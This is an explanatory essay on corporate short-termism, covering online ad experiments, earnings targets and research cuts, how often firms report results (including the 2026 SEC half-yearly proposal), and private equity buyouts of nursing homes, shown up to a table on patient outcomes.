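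One way to measure what people learn during a test is to end it by showing both groups the same thing. For example, one group might see extra ads for three months while the other sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. If the first group now clicks less, it must be because of what its members learned during those three months.

This method gives no answer until the three months are over, so the researchers also showed the extra ads to a new random sample of users each day. These users saw the same ads that day as the people who had been seeing extra ads for weeks, but were used to the normal number. As before, any difference in clicking came from past experience, and Google could follow it as it grew. The researchers tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off.

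Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) explain in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove these changes. They measured quality by an ad's relevance and by the page it led to. Google could assess both immediately, so it could predict the delayed effect of many new changes without a three-month study each time.

In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on search ads at Google, reported that this was good for both users and the business. A company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would have had little reason to cut the number of ads.

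Google could measure the delayed effect because it could assign ads at random to very many people, it already recorded their clicks, and their habits changed within months. The family with the repair shops has none of these advantages for finding out whether training will keep customers loyal in five years. A nursing home can count occupied beds more easily than it can judge good care. Even Google's experiments were unsuited to showing how advertisers would respond.

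Other online firms have found that short tests usually show correctly whether a change will help or harm in the long run. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, launch decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95 percent of cases.

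The exceptions tend to involve quality, pricing and aggressive attempts to earn money from users, where a firm is most likely to sacrifice its long-term interests. Facebook removed some of the quality controls on what a random group of users saw. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube gave less prominence to videos it classed as trashy, viewing time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of the comparison group.

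Even a measure that seems to reflect satisfaction can rise as a service gets worse. In an experiment in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), users who saw more ads made up to 3 percent more searches, but their daily engagement was about 2 percent lower. They may have searched more because they had not found what they wanted. When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant, users likewise made more searches to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often.

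Sigerson and colleagues caution that public evidence on long-run effects is scarce. Firms usually stop tests early when the effects are very large, so the changes they follow for a year or more are not typical. A proxy can also stop predicting long-run effects once a firm tries to raise it. Suppose past tests show that people who are active on day 7 tend to remain active on day 60. A team could send everyone a notification every seven days, which would raise day-7 activity without making anyone more likely to stay. The experts concluded that only long experiments can show whether a proxy is still predictive. Even a few are useful, but each requires the firm to withhold a better version of its product from some customers.

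## Do earnings targets make firms cut worthwhile investment?

In a late 2003 survey of executives at 401 companies, mostly chief financial officers, 78 percent said they would accept some loss of value in exchange for smoother earnings (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005, *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*). Edmans and colleagues cite this figure as the share who would sacrifice value to meet an earnings target, but the survey question was about avoiding ups and downs in profit.

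The executives also considered what their company might do if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. Eighty percent agreed that it might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance. Fifty-five percent agreed that it might delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 percent said it might change its accounting assumptions. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom were recent, so executives may have been unusually reluctant to meet targets through accounting changes, or to admit to doing so.

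A cut in discretionary spending may only remove waste, but Graham and colleagues also described a project that was clearly worth doing. It would return 16 percent at a firm with a 12 percent cost of capital, and it was no riskier than the rest of the business. It would also reduce current earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected the firm to earn $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with the project | Average chance that the company would go ahead |
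|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row. When it would make the company miss its target, the average chance of going ahead fell by 21 percentage points, and the share of executives who were certain to approve it fell from 45 to 18 percent. But executives were no keener on it when the company would miss by a wide margin anyway, which surprised the researchers. Some executives may dislike reporting lower earnings whether or not a target is within reach.

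Executives gave reasons that resemble Stein's model. They said investors assume that any well-run company can find an extra cent or two of profit, so a narrow miss suggests hidden trouble. They also worried about their careers, and one told the interviewers, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." More than three-quarters said that meeting targets helps the management team's reputation, while only 40 percent said it helps employees earn bonuses.

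Only about one in ten of the executives approached completed the survey, and their companies were larger than average. People may also act differently from how they say they would. The researchers suspected that executives would understate behaviour that reflects badly on them, but most did not think this behaviour did. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed said that every company would or should take such steps if they were legal and the sacrifice was not too large. *Value destruction and financial reporting decisions*, a later article by Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, concluded that firms striving to hit earnings targets destroy more value than recent high-profile frauds did, but answers about what executives would do are weak support for a comparison of that size.

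### What firms do when profit is close to the target

Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, studied about 1,500 listed American firms between 1990 and 2018, which together accounted for roughly half of the country's research spending. In his analysis of research and patents, he compared each firm's annual profit with the median analyst forecast at the start of that year. Many more firms finished just above the forecast than just below it. After 2002, profits were about 1.8 times as likely to exceed the forecast by up to 10 percent as to miss it by up to 10 percent.

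If profits depended only on trading conditions and luck, there would be no reason for them to cluster on one side of the forecast. Terry then compared the firms on either side.

| Outcome | Firms that just met the forecast, compared with firms that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending, including advertising | 3.5 points lower |
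| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | 2.0 points lower, but possibly due to chance |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6 percent higher |
| Chance that these executives left in the following year | 2.8 points lower (the average was 12.3 percent) |

The pattern fits the accounting rules, under which cutting research raises this year's profit much more than cutting the same amount from spending on a new factory. The fall in patents suggests that firms did less research, rather than just moving the cost to another line in the accounts. When Terry weighted patents by market value or by citations from later patents, he again found lower growth, though the estimates were less certain.

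Terry warns that these gaps do not measure the effect of meeting a target. If a college gives a scholarship to everyone who scores at least 70 in an exam, luck largely decides who scores 70 and who scores 69, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the scholarship. Managers have much more control over which side of a target they finish on. A firm may be just above the target because it cut research, while a similar firm that refused to cut is just below. The gap is good evidence that some managers cut research to reach the target, but it doesn't measure how much research would rise if nobody set targets.

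The firms on either side of the forecast may also differ in other ways. In the model Terry built to interpret his data, stronger firms have larger research budgets and can trim them more easily, so they are more likely to finish just above the forecast. These firms still earn more in later years, even though the cuts do them some harm. This may explain why some studies find that firms that alter their operations to reach a benchmark do well afterwards. Some strong firms may also cut research as a signal, as Aghamolla and colleagues argued.

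The pressure can do harm even when the gap is small. A manager who cannot predict profit precisely may cut research early in case the year turns out badly. Some firms that do this will still miss the target, so research falls both at firms that meet the target and at firms that miss it, and comparing the two groups doesn't detect the cuts. In Terry's simulations, when managers can predict profit less precisely, the gap in research shrinks but the total harm to growth increases.

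### How pressure can help shareholders but slow growth

In Terry's model, managers enjoy running large research programmes and spend more on them than shareholders would like. The board of directors can restrain this spending by tying managers' pay to meeting an earnings target, or by not protecting them from the market's reaction when they miss it.

Suppose B is the present value of the extra profit from the last dollar of research. Shareholders want the firm to keep spending until B falls to $1. The manager stops where:

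B = 1 − φ + θf

φ is the personal benefit the manager gets from each dollar of research, θ is the penalty for missing the target, and f is how much another dollar of research raises the chance of missing it. In the simplest version, the board sets θ so that θf equals φ. The two then cancel out, and the manager spends exactly what shareholders want.

Terry estimated φ at about 9 cents and the average θf at about 2.4 cents. Managers therefore treat a dollar of research as if it cost 93 cents, compared with 91 cents without the pressure. By a rough calculation from these estimates, with everything else held fixed, managers would spend about 18 percent more on research than shareholders want if there were no pressure, and about 13 percent more with it. Boards don't increase the penalty further because managers who can see that profit will be close to the target cut research suddenly, including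 projects that shareholders would want to keep.

Society benefits from more research than shareholders want to fund, because other firms build on a company's discoveries and customers value new products at more than the price they pay. In Terry's model, managers would choose too little research for society even without pressure to meet earnings targets. That pressure reduces research further, bringing it closer to the level that is best for shareholders.

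Removing the pressure to meet earnings targets would reduce the average firm's value by about 1.25 percent, or $189 million, and the median firm's value by $34 million. But the economy would grow by about 2.05 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and output would be about 0.25 percent higher after five years. The faster growth would continue, so households would benefit as much as they would from a permanent 1.1 percent rise in consumption.

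These figures depend on how the model is set up:

| Version of the model | Firm value lost without pressure | Extra growth per year (basis points) | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.25% | 4.7 | 1.15% |
| Projects vary in quality, and only managers know which are good | 0.60% | 2.3 | 0.55% |
| Matched to growth in productivity instead of 2 percent growth | 0.44% | 1.8 | 0.37% |
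| Estimated from research-intensive firms only | 1.71% | 6.0 | 1.47% |
| Estimated from less research-intensive firms only | 0.57% | 2.1 | 0.50% |

The gain to shareholders is less well supported than it appears from the numbers. Terry assumes that boards choose the penalty that maximizes the firm's value, and that they could choose no penalty. Pressure therefore cannot make shareholders worse off in his model, and the data determine only the size of the gain. He also has no direct evidence that managers overspend on research, but infers it from how tightly profits cluster above forecasts and how research spending moves with sales and profits.

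Stein's model, in which the pressure comes from investors who cannot see what managers are doing, could produce the same clustering. In that model, no board has chosen the pressure, and shareholders lose. Terry acknowledges that some of the pressure probably comes from the market. The harm to growth depends less on where the pressure comes from, because firms do less research in both cases, but its size would change. Terry's model also exaggerates how closely research follows sales. The correlation between their growth rates is 0.67 in the model but only 0.17 in the data.

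### When customers and workers bear the cost

Managers can also reach a target by charging customers more. Errico, Lavia and Pollio applied Terry's comparison to markups in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism* (2025). A markup measures how far a firm's prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit. Markups grew 1.36 percentage points faster at firms that just met forecasts than at firms that just missed, a gap of about a quarter of the typical yearly change. The researchers could not tell from the data whether firms had raised list prices, offered fewer discounts or sold more of their most profitable products. Accounting adjustments may also explain some of the gap.

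Higher prices may drive customers away later. Errico and colleagues counted positive and negative sentences about customers in earnings call transcripts. Over two years, this measure worsened by almost 10 percent more at firms that had just met their forecast. The measure reflects how executives talk about customers, not what customers think, and the sample was much smaller than the markup sample. Still, the result suggests that managers knew they were putting future sales at risk. Stein predicted this behaviour at firms whose customers cannot easily switch.

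Errico and colleagues then built a model much like Terry's, but in which managers choose prices instead of research spending. The managers like having many customers, so without an earnings target they charge less than shareholders want. Pressure to meet a target raises markups by about 0.2 percent and annual profits by 1.2 percent. Households end up better off and can consume 0.07 percent more each year, because they own the firms and their extra income from profits outweighs the higher prices.

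That conclusion holds only if households share the profits evenly, since the model treats them all as alike. In reality, a customer who owns no shares pays the higher price and receives none of the profit. Households are also more likely to lose overall where customers are more sensitive to price, because managers under pressure then raise prices more aggressively.

Pressure to meet earnings targets may lead to more workplace injuries. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used workplace records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American safety regulator, and found higher injury and illness rates at firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts than at firms that missed them or beat them comfortably. MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017) reports a difference of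 5 to 15 percent across 868 firms. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that met or just beat forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the other firms.

Comparing these three groups is somewhat more convincing than comparing only firms on either side of a target. If injuries simply rose or fell with a firm's success, firms that just met forecasts should have had an injury rate between those of the other two groups, but they had the highest. Injuries also rose with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which can include safety training and maintenance. But Caskey and Ozel could not assign earnings pressure at random, so the injuries might have another cause, such as a rush of orders that both lifted profit to the target and tired the staff.

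Analysts may also make workplaces safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight of managers is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers also discuss safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts are present. These findings are compatible with those of Caskey and Ozel, because analysts could discourage carelessness in most years while managers are still tempted to cut corners when profit is a cent short of the forecast.

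### Which evidence best shows cause and effect?

To establish cause, researchers need cases where short-term pressure rises for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects. Showing that chief executives invest less when they sell shares isn't enough, because expecting weak demand can lead a chief executive both to sell his shares and to postpone a new factory, without either decision causing the other.

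Vesting dates largely avoid this problem, because boards set them years before they could know current demand. *Equity Vesting and Investment* found that investment growth fell in quarters when more equity was due to vest, by an amount equal to about 0.2 percent of a firm's total assets a year. Analysts also raised their profit forecasts in those quarters, as they might if they saw lower costs but not the later harm.

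Boards could still have matched vesting dates to the company's investment plans. If a chief executive received shares at the start of a three-year building programme, they might vest just as spending was due to fall anyway. Ladika and Sautner (2016), whose work Edmans and colleagues discuss, studied the effects of FAS 123R, a new American accounting rule that required companies to record share options as an expense. Some companies let their executives' options vest early to avoid part of this charge, and their investment fell. The rule did not depend on any one company's investment plans, but each company chose whether to bring vesting forward.

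Both studies support the view that concern about the current share price causes managers to invest less. They are better evidence of causation than the gaps around forecasts, but vesting doesn't change the earnings target, and a chief executive whose shares are about to vest might cut spending either to reach the target or to raise profit well above it.

The main evidence on whether the lost investment was worthwhile is still the lower returns that Edmans and colleagues found after buybacks and takeovers. A typical-sized increase in vesting equity raised the chance of a buyback in a given quarter by only 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 37.5 percent, and the chance of a takeover by 0.6 points, from an average of 15.8 percent.

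In the published version of their study in 2022, Edmans and colleagues reported that firms with more vesting equity were also more likely to write down goodwill later. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays for a company beyond the value of its identifiable assets, so a write-down often means that the buyer paid too much. This finding strengthens the case that share-price pressure leads some chief executives to waste their owners' money. It is only indirect evidence about the missing investment, because firms did not fund the buybacks by cutting investment. Edmans and colleagues suggest barring chief executives from selling shares for a short time after a buyback, so that they gain less from a temporary rise in the price.

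## Does reporting results more often make firms invest less?

Reporting rules affect how often investors get new figures on which to base a company's share price. In the theory of Gigler and colleagues, frequent reports can push managers towards quick projects, because a slow one may look like a failure at the first report. Some executives agree. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) quotes Paul Polman, who stopped issuing quarterly reports as head of the consumer goods company Unilever. He said its managers no longer discussed whether to delay a product launch by a month or two to meet quarterly commitments.

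Polman was defending his own policy, so his word is weak evidence. Comparing American companies today can't show the effect of reporting more often, because the SEC requires all of them to report quarterly. Kraft and colleagues therefore studied the years when the reporting rules were changing.

### When American firms had to report more often

The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. The New York Stock Exchange acted before the SEC, and by the mid-1950s about 90 percent of its active domestic companies reported every quarter. The American Stock Exchange began pressing its companies to do so only in 1962. Firms therefore switched at different times, and whenever one group had to report more often, others kept their existing schedule.

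This allowed Kraft and colleagues to make a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Suppose firms that switch cut their yearly investment from 10 to 7 percent of their assets. Over the same years, similar firms that already reported quarterly cut theirs from 8.5 to 7.5 percent. The second group's fall of 1 point reflects whatever was happening to everyone, such as a recession. The estimated effect of switching is the other 2 points:

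(7 − 10) − (7.5 − 8.5) = −2

The method works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel had nobody switched.

Kraft and colleagues matched 545 firms that had to start reporting more often with similar-sized firms in the same broad industry that already reported quarterly. After the change, yearly capital spending fell by 1.9 percent of total assets relative to the matched firms. Net growth in fixed assets, which also counts acquisitions, disposals and depreciation, fell by 1.5 percent of assets. The average firm in their wider sample spent 8.6 percent of its assets a year on capital projects, so the drop in capital spending was about a fifth of the normal level. The drop lasted for at least the five years the researchers followed.

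Investment in the two groups had moved together in the two years before the switch. The changes came in three waves, around 1955, 1962 and 1970, so a single boom or recession is unlikely to explain the result. The result also held when the researchers matched firms on their earlier investment and profitability.

Before the switch, the affected firms invested more than the firms that already reported quarterly, by 1.4 percent of assets. Afterwards there was no detectable gap, as expected if frequent reporting had already been reducing the other firms' investment. The gap could also have closed because fast-growing firms slowed down as they matured, but adjusting for each firm's age and accumulated profits made little difference.

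Kraft and colleagues cite earlier research showing that more frequent reports also made it cheaper for firms to raise money. That should have encouraged investment, which makes the fall in investment more striking.

The figures cover factories and equipment, because more than 80 percent of the sample had no record of research spending. Stein expected managers to avoid cutting investments that outsiders can see, so a fall in this visible spending is a little surprising. Kraft and colleagues explain that new equipment may take several quarters to increase sales, so early results can look weak even when investors know about the investment.

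### Was the lost investment worthwhile?

Frequent reports can also stop managers from wasting money, in which case a fall in investment would be a good thing. To test this explanation, Kraft and colleagues first checked how the firms performed afterwards. A firm that had only cut waste should have produced as much as before with fewer assets.

| Measure, relative to matched firms | First two years | Next three years |
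|---|---|---|
| Sales per dollar of assets | 8 cents lower, but possibly due to chance | 12 cents lower |
| Profit as a share of assets | No clear change | 1.4 points lower |
| Sales growth | 4.9 points lower | 5.8 points lower |

Performance got worse, which suggests that the firms had given up good projects. But the firms that had to switch were growing faster and earning more than the others beforehand, and unusually good results tend to fade. This test also had fewer controls than the main one.

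The second test compared industries by how quickly their investments paid off. On average, about 26 percent of the profit an investment produced over six years arrived in the first year, but some industries were much slower. In the slower half, capital investment fell by about 3 percent of assets after the switch. In the faster half, it did not fall significantly. Firms also did not reduce their cash, inventories or credit to customers, all of which usually pay off quickly.

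This pattern is hard to explain if managers were cutting waste of every kind. It fits short-termism better, although managers may find waste easier to hide in projects that take years to show results.

Newer research on the same period suggests that frequent reporting may also have benefits. In *More frequent financial reporting and market feedback effect*, Hillegeist, Kausar, Kraft and colleagues (2026) studied American firms that began reporting more often between 1950 and 1974. After the change, investment followed share prices more closely, and profitability rose. They argue that frequent reports made share prices more informative, so managers could learn from prices which investments were promising.

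The two findings about investment are compatible, because a firm could invest less overall and still choose its projects better. The findings about profit conflict. Skipping slow projects can raise profit for a while, but Kraft and colleagues found no such rise in the first two years. The fall in profit is therefore weak evidence that the lost investment was worthwhile, and the case that firms were short-termist depends more on the difference between fast and slow industries.

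*Financial Reporting Frequency and Corporate Innovation* (Fu, Kraft and colleagues, 2020) compared firms' patents in the three years before and after they had to start reporting more often. Relative to similar firms in other industries, these firms produced 1.87 fewer patents. Their patents also received 19.58 fewer citations from other firms' later patents and were worth $1.76 million less, judging by how share prices moved when the patents were granted. The drop in citations suggests that the lost patents were not all for trivial ideas.

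Fu and colleagues used the same set of reporting dates as Kraft and colleagues, so their finding is more a second outcome from one historical episode than an independent confirmation. Listed firms' patents dipped around 1970, but an increase from private firms, universities and other inventors more than made up for it, so a fall at listed firms doesn't mean that society lost as many inventions. Fu and colleagues warn that this comparison cannot establish a cause.

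They also looked at how investors reacted to news about the rules. When the SEC announced its quarterly requirement in September 1969, shares in firms that reported half-yearly fell by 1 percent over three days, while those of firms already reporting quarterly barely moved. In August 2018 President Trump asked the SEC on Twitter to consider half-yearly reporting. Over the next three days, shares in firms that had recently filed patents rose by 0.6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for other firms.

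If investors expect managers to skip good projects, share prices should fall as soon as a rule requiring more frequent reports becomes likely. But the 1969 fall was only weakly significant, and it may partly reflect the cost of preparing extra reports. Firms with patents also differ from other firms in many ways that could affect a three-day return.

### Why did British investment not fall?

From 2007 to 2014, the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish interim management statements between their half-yearly reports, under an EU directive. Researchers could therefore study what happened both when the requirement began and when it ended. *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) compared companies that had to start publishing these statements with companies that already reported quarterly by choice.

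Capital spending fell in both groups after the rule began, as expected in a financial crisis. The difference between the two falls was too small to distinguish from zero, as were the differences in research spending, intangible assets, and total property and equipment. The researchers also found no effect in oil and biotechnology, where investments take a long time to pay off. Nor did they find one when they replaced 2008 to 2010 with 2011 to 2013.

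The British rule required much less than the American one. Companies had to explain important events and describe their financial position in general terms, but they did not have to publish quarterly sales or profit. In 2008, 94 percent of the firms newly required to report issued what Nallareddy and colleagues call qualitative statements, which lacked figures for sales, profit or both. Among firms that had already been reporting voluntarily, the share giving both figures fell from 52 percent in 2005 to 19 percent in 2010.

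Kraft and colleagues see this as the main reason for the different results. Without a quarterly profit figure, investors have no early number that could make a slow project look like a failure. Nallareddy and colleagues tested this explanation on only the firms that did publish figures, and again found no effect on investment. But only about 4 percent of the firms that had to switch gave both figures, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

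The "qualitative" statements were also more informative than that label suggests. The researchers read a random sample of 100 from 2010 and found that 47 percent contained other numbers, such as key industry measures. The share of British companies that published forecasts of annual sales or earnings also rose, from 28 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2010, and many firms updated these forecasts in their interim statements. Investors therefore had new information on which to judge managers, and investment still held up relative to the comparison group. This weakens the argument that any extra scrutiny makes firms short-sighted, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of compulsory profit figures.

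After the requirement ended in November 2014, only 45 firms, or 9 percent of the sample, had stopped reporting as often by October 2016. They lost some coverage by analysts but did not invest more than other firms. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison, because the firms chose to stop and the researchers compared only 2014 with 2015. A company that wanted to plan further ahead would probably not have finished a new factory by 2015.

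Practitioners told Nallareddy and colleagues that many firms kept issuing the reports because they already had the staff and systems to produce them, so stopping would save little. They added that some firms feared investors would take silence as a sign of weak prospects.

### Evidence from the rest of Europe and Singapore

Firms that report more often may change their operations to raise short-term earnings, a practice called real earnings management, even if their total investment does not change. In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting*, Ernstberger, Link and colleagues (2017) found more of this at firms that had to start publishing interim statements under new EU rules, especially where investors put more pressure on the share price and where the statements contained little information. Operating performance improved briefly and then declined, as it would if firms had raised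 current profit at the expense of future profit.

An early version, *The real business effects of quarterly reporting* (2011), also reported larger effects at firms with short-term investors and in more competitive industries.

Nallareddy and colleagues doubt these results. They point out that the study's financial database fills in missing quarterly figures by dividing up half-yearly ones, regardless of what the company published. The affected firms and the comparison firms also came from different countries, whose economies may have been diverging. The estimated manipulation was about one and a half times the firms' earnings, which is hard to believe. When Nallareddy and colleagues repeated the analysis for the United Kingdom, using reports they had checked by hand, they found no increase in real earnings management. This doesn't rule out an effect elsewhere in Europe, but the evidence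 for one is fragile.

Singapore's rule was closer to the American one. From 2003, companies with a market value above S$75 million had to publish full quarterly financial statements. *The effect of mandatory quarterly reporting on firm value* (Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus, 2019) compared companies just above this threshold with those just below it, which should otherwise be similar.

The researchers found no sign that quarterly reporting made managers invest short-sightedly or gave investors better information about the firms near the threshold. But it reduced these firms' value by 5 percent, which the researchers attribute to the burden on small companies.

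A lack of detailed figures might explain the British result, but it cannot explain this one. However, the comparison covers only small companies, which may attract too few analysts for a quarterly profit target to matter much. A large company followed by dozens of analysts could react differently.

*Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism* found in a laboratory experiment that more frequent reporting modestly increased short-termism. Because the experiment changed only how often people reported, this supports a causal effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real company. Letting participants tell others how much they planned to invest, without holding them to it, reduced overinvestment, but only when reports were infrequent. Half-yearly reports might therefore work better if managers also explain their plans.

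Hwa Young Kim's theoretical dissertation shows that less frequent reporting could even make short-termism worse. When a company reports rarely, traders have more reason to find information for themselves, and their trading also affects the share price. If the company's reports are noisy enough, managers can become more short-sighted than under frequent reporting. This is one possible reason why the evidence varies between countries, but nobody has shown that it explains the differences described here.

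Requiring companies to report profits probably reduced long-term investment at some American firms in the 1950s and 1960s. The later studies give little reason to expect that investment would generally rise if companies today reported less often.

### The American proposal for half-yearly reports

On 5 May, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, and one annual report instead of reporting quarterly. The half-yearly report would contain the same kinds of information as the quarterly form, but cover six months. Companies would choose by ticking a box on their annual report, and those that left it blank would continue to report quarterly (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*).

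The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. He also hoped the change would encourage companies to go public and stay public. President Trump had emphasized short-termism more when he called for half-yearly reporting in September 2025, to help managers run their companies for the long term.

The SEC estimated that the proposal would bring benefits of about $394 million a year and cost about $159 million, according to Lewis's economic analysis for MFA (2026), an investment industry group. The net benefit is $235 million a year, and an effect on investment could easily be larger. If investment fell by 1.5 percent of assets, firms would invest $15 billion less a year for every $1 trillion of assets. If each dollar of that investment would have been worth 5 cents more than it cost, firms would lose $750 million of value. The merits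 of the proposal therefore depend heavily on whether the American result from the 1950s and 1960s still holds, and whether reporting less often would reverse it.

Other critics share the view of the professors in Knowledge at Wharton that the SEC is too optimistic. CCMR (2026), an independent research organization on financial regulation, reviewed the academic research and concluded that the potential benefits were unclear. CII's *Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting with Semiannual* (2026), from a group representing institutional investors, describes quarterly reports as a reality check on share prices. CII also doubts that these reports significantly reduce the number of listed companies.

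Other opponents think the SEC is wrong about what causes short-termism. In a survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investors, 85 percent of respondents said that managers' incentives and pay matter significantly more for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. AFREF, a campaign group, blames executive pay and the threat of activist hedge funds. The studies of vesting shares support the point about pay, and they use much more recent data than the American studies of reporting.

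The proposal has some academic supporters. Rice Business' *10-Q Rarely Breaks Earnings News So Why Keep It* describes a comment letter in favour of letting companies choose how often to report, provided the SEC keeps the rule against sharing important information with selected investors first. The Shadow SEC (2026), an independent group that comments on the regulator's work, would rather keep quarterly reports compulsory but regards giving companies a choice as the second-best solution.

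By 8 August, 99.5 percent of the more than 170,000 original comment letters sent to the SEC opposed the change, according to a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach cited in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. Zach (2026) writes in *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* that no federal rule proposal has ever met so much opposition. When the SEC asked for views on reporting frequency in 2018, it received only 89 letters, according to his *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting 2018 Comment Letter Tracker*. The letters against the change show how strongly investors object, but they are not evidence of how companies would invest. The SEC had apparently not adopted a final rule by early December 2026.

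Even if frequent reporting does make firms invest less, letting them report half-yearly may change little for many managers. Cohen and colleagues, who are corporate lawyers, expect many companies that choose half-yearly reports to keep announcing important financial results every quarter, at least at first, which would leave their earnings targets in place. Lenders often require quarterly figures, and regular announcements make it easier to raise money and to let executives trade their shares. Smaller companies are more likely to stop quarterly announcements altogether.

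In Germany, stock exchange rules limited the effect of a similar reform. After the EU dropped its requirement, the exchange still made companies in its top segment report quarterly, though in much less detail, according to IR Impact's *Europeans weigh quarterly reporting*. *The Deregulation of Quarterly Reporting and Its Effects on Information Asymmetry* found that the reform widened the gap between what different investors knew and, on average, reduced the value of firms listed in Frankfurt.

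The SEC's proposal would let each company choose whether to switch to half-yearly reports, which has a further weakness if short-termism works as Stein described. A company with good long-term projects might gain from reporting less often, but investors could suspect that it has something to hide. Switching would not raise that suspicion if every company had to do it.

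## What happened to care when private equity bought nursing homes and hospitals?

Private equity firms buy whole companies, run them for a few years and then sell them. The companies usually have no public share price and announce no quarterly earnings, so their managers escape the pressures that supporters of half-yearly reporting complain about. But the owners' plans to sell soon and their heavy borrowing may create new reasons to neglect the long run. Researchers have studied the effects most closely in American nursing homes and hospitals, where poor care can kill people.

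### How a buyout fund earns its return

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) describes how private equity firms work. A firm raises a fund from investors, and most funds have ten years to return the money, so they typically hold a company for three to seven years. The fund's managers usually receive 2 percent of its value each year, plus 20 percent of any profit from selling a company.

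Borrowing magnifies that profit. Suppose a fund buys a chain of nursing homes for $100 million, using $25 million of its investors' money and $75 million of debt. The chain, not the fund, owes the debt. If the chain's value rises to $120 million, the fund can sell it, repay the debt and keep $45 million, a gain of 80 percent before interest. If the value falls to $80 million, the fund loses 80 percent of its money. The managers would receive $4 million of the gain but would share the loss only if they had invested their own money, so they have good reason to take risks.

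A fund can also take money out before it sells the company. It may charge the company fees for advice and supervision, or sell the company's buildings and pass the cash to investors, leaving the company to pay rent. In 2007 the Carlyle Group bought HCR ManorCare, the largest American nursing home operator, for about $6.3 billion, three-quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the buildings for $6.1 billion. ManorCare eventually could not pay its rent and interest, and entered bankruptcy in 2018.

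### Why care is hard for buyers to judge

Families choosing a nursing home can see where it is but not how likely patients are to die there. About a third of the patients in Gupta and colleagues' data went to the nearest home, and half travelled less than five miles. Many were frail or confused and had to choose soon after a hospital stay.

Prices don't reward good care, because the government provides about 75 percent of the average nursing home's revenue at rates that don't depend on quality. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, pays roughly $515 a day for a patient, and Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, pays about $209. Nurses account for around half of a home's operating costs, so an owner can raise profit by employing fewer of them, as long as patients keep coming. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts neglect under these conditions, because a fund's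 managers are strongly rewarded for profit and not at all for care that nobody measures.

Buyouts could also improve care. In other industries, researchers have found that private equity owners improved management, workplace safety and the range of products. A home with better managers and easier access to loans might look after its patients better.

### Deaths in nursing homes

Gupta and colleagues identified 1,674 nursing homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals between 2004 and 2015. They compared these with other for-profit homes, using records of 4.2 million Medicare patients who stayed for a short time, usually to recover from hospital treatment. About 18 percent of the patients died during their stay or in the following 90 days.

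In a simple difference-in-differences comparison, this death rate rose by 0.3 percentage points after a buyout. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients, who had less dementia and needed less help in daily life. If the records did not fully reflect how much healthier these patients were, the simple comparison would understate any harm.

The researchers therefore compared patients by how much nearer they lived to a home owned by private equity than to any other home. Suppose that living nearer leads an extra 10 patients in every 100 to choose such a home, and that 0.2 more in every 100 die than among patients who live farther away. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the extra deaths must come from those 10 patients, whose risk of death has risen by 2 percentage points. The researchers also compared each home with itself before the buyout, so lasting differences between homes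 could not explain the result.

| Outcome after a buyout | Simple comparison | Comparison using distance |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths during the stay or within 90 days | 0.3 points higher | 2.0 points higher |
| Amount billed for the stay | 2.5% lower | 8% higher |
| Patients who became less mobile | 3.2 points more | 1.5 points more, but possibly due to chance |
| Patients who developed pressure ulcers | 0.7 points more | No clear change |
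| Patients whose pain got worse | 2.7 points more | 2.2 points more, but possibly due to chance |

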